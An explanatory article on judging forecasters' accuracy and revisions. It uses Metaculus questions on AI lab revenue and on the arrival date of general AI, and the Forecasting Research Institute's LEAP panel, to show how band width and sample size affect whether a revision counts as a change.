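The forecasters say their misses were mostly about timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war, which happened by 2022. An evaluator could allow more time, but that also raises the base rate. An event with a 20% chance each year has a 59% chance of happening within four years.

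### When forecasters change their minds

Revisions to forecasts are easy to test when the question resolves soon. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) concerned the companies' combined annualised revenue at the end of 2025. The median forecast rose from $15.7 billion in early 2025 to $29.9 billion by August. Epoch AI puts the outcome at $30.4 billion, so the revision was in the right direction and nearly the right size. Some of the revision reflected news, since OpenAI alone had reached $13 billion by August. New participants may also account for part of the change, because the question had only 7 forecasters at the first reading and 13 at the second.

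Revisions to the date of general AI are much harder to judge, because whether the date moved later, earlier or stayed flat depends on which two forecasts are compared and how wide the band is. On Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system was July 2032 in August 2025, later moved to June 2033, and was October 2032 by July 2026. With a six-month band, both the first move (11 months later) and the second (8 months earlier) count as changes, but the net move of three months counts as flat. With a nine-month band, only the first move counts as a change.

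Neither of these moves can be judged until general AI arrives or July 2032 passes without it. A later forecast can't settle this, because it is also an opinion about an unknown date. The move to June 2033 was right if general AI arrives after July 2032, and the move back was right if it arrives before June 2033. If it arrives between those dates, both moves were right, although they went in opposite directions.

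The same applies to LEAP's repeated question about AI's impact by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than that. If these shares refer to the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, about 40 people moved up and 29 moved down. If moves up and down were equally likely, a split at least this favourable to "up" would occur 11% of the time, so with a one-point threshold there isn't clear evidence that the panel as a whole moved in either direction.

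Researchers can test earlier whether revisions are predictable. If forecasters use all the information they have, their last revision should not help predict their next one. A long run of small moves in the same direction would suggest that they react too slowly to news, and constant reversals would suggest that they overreact. The test needs many revisions, and the three Metaculus dates give only two.
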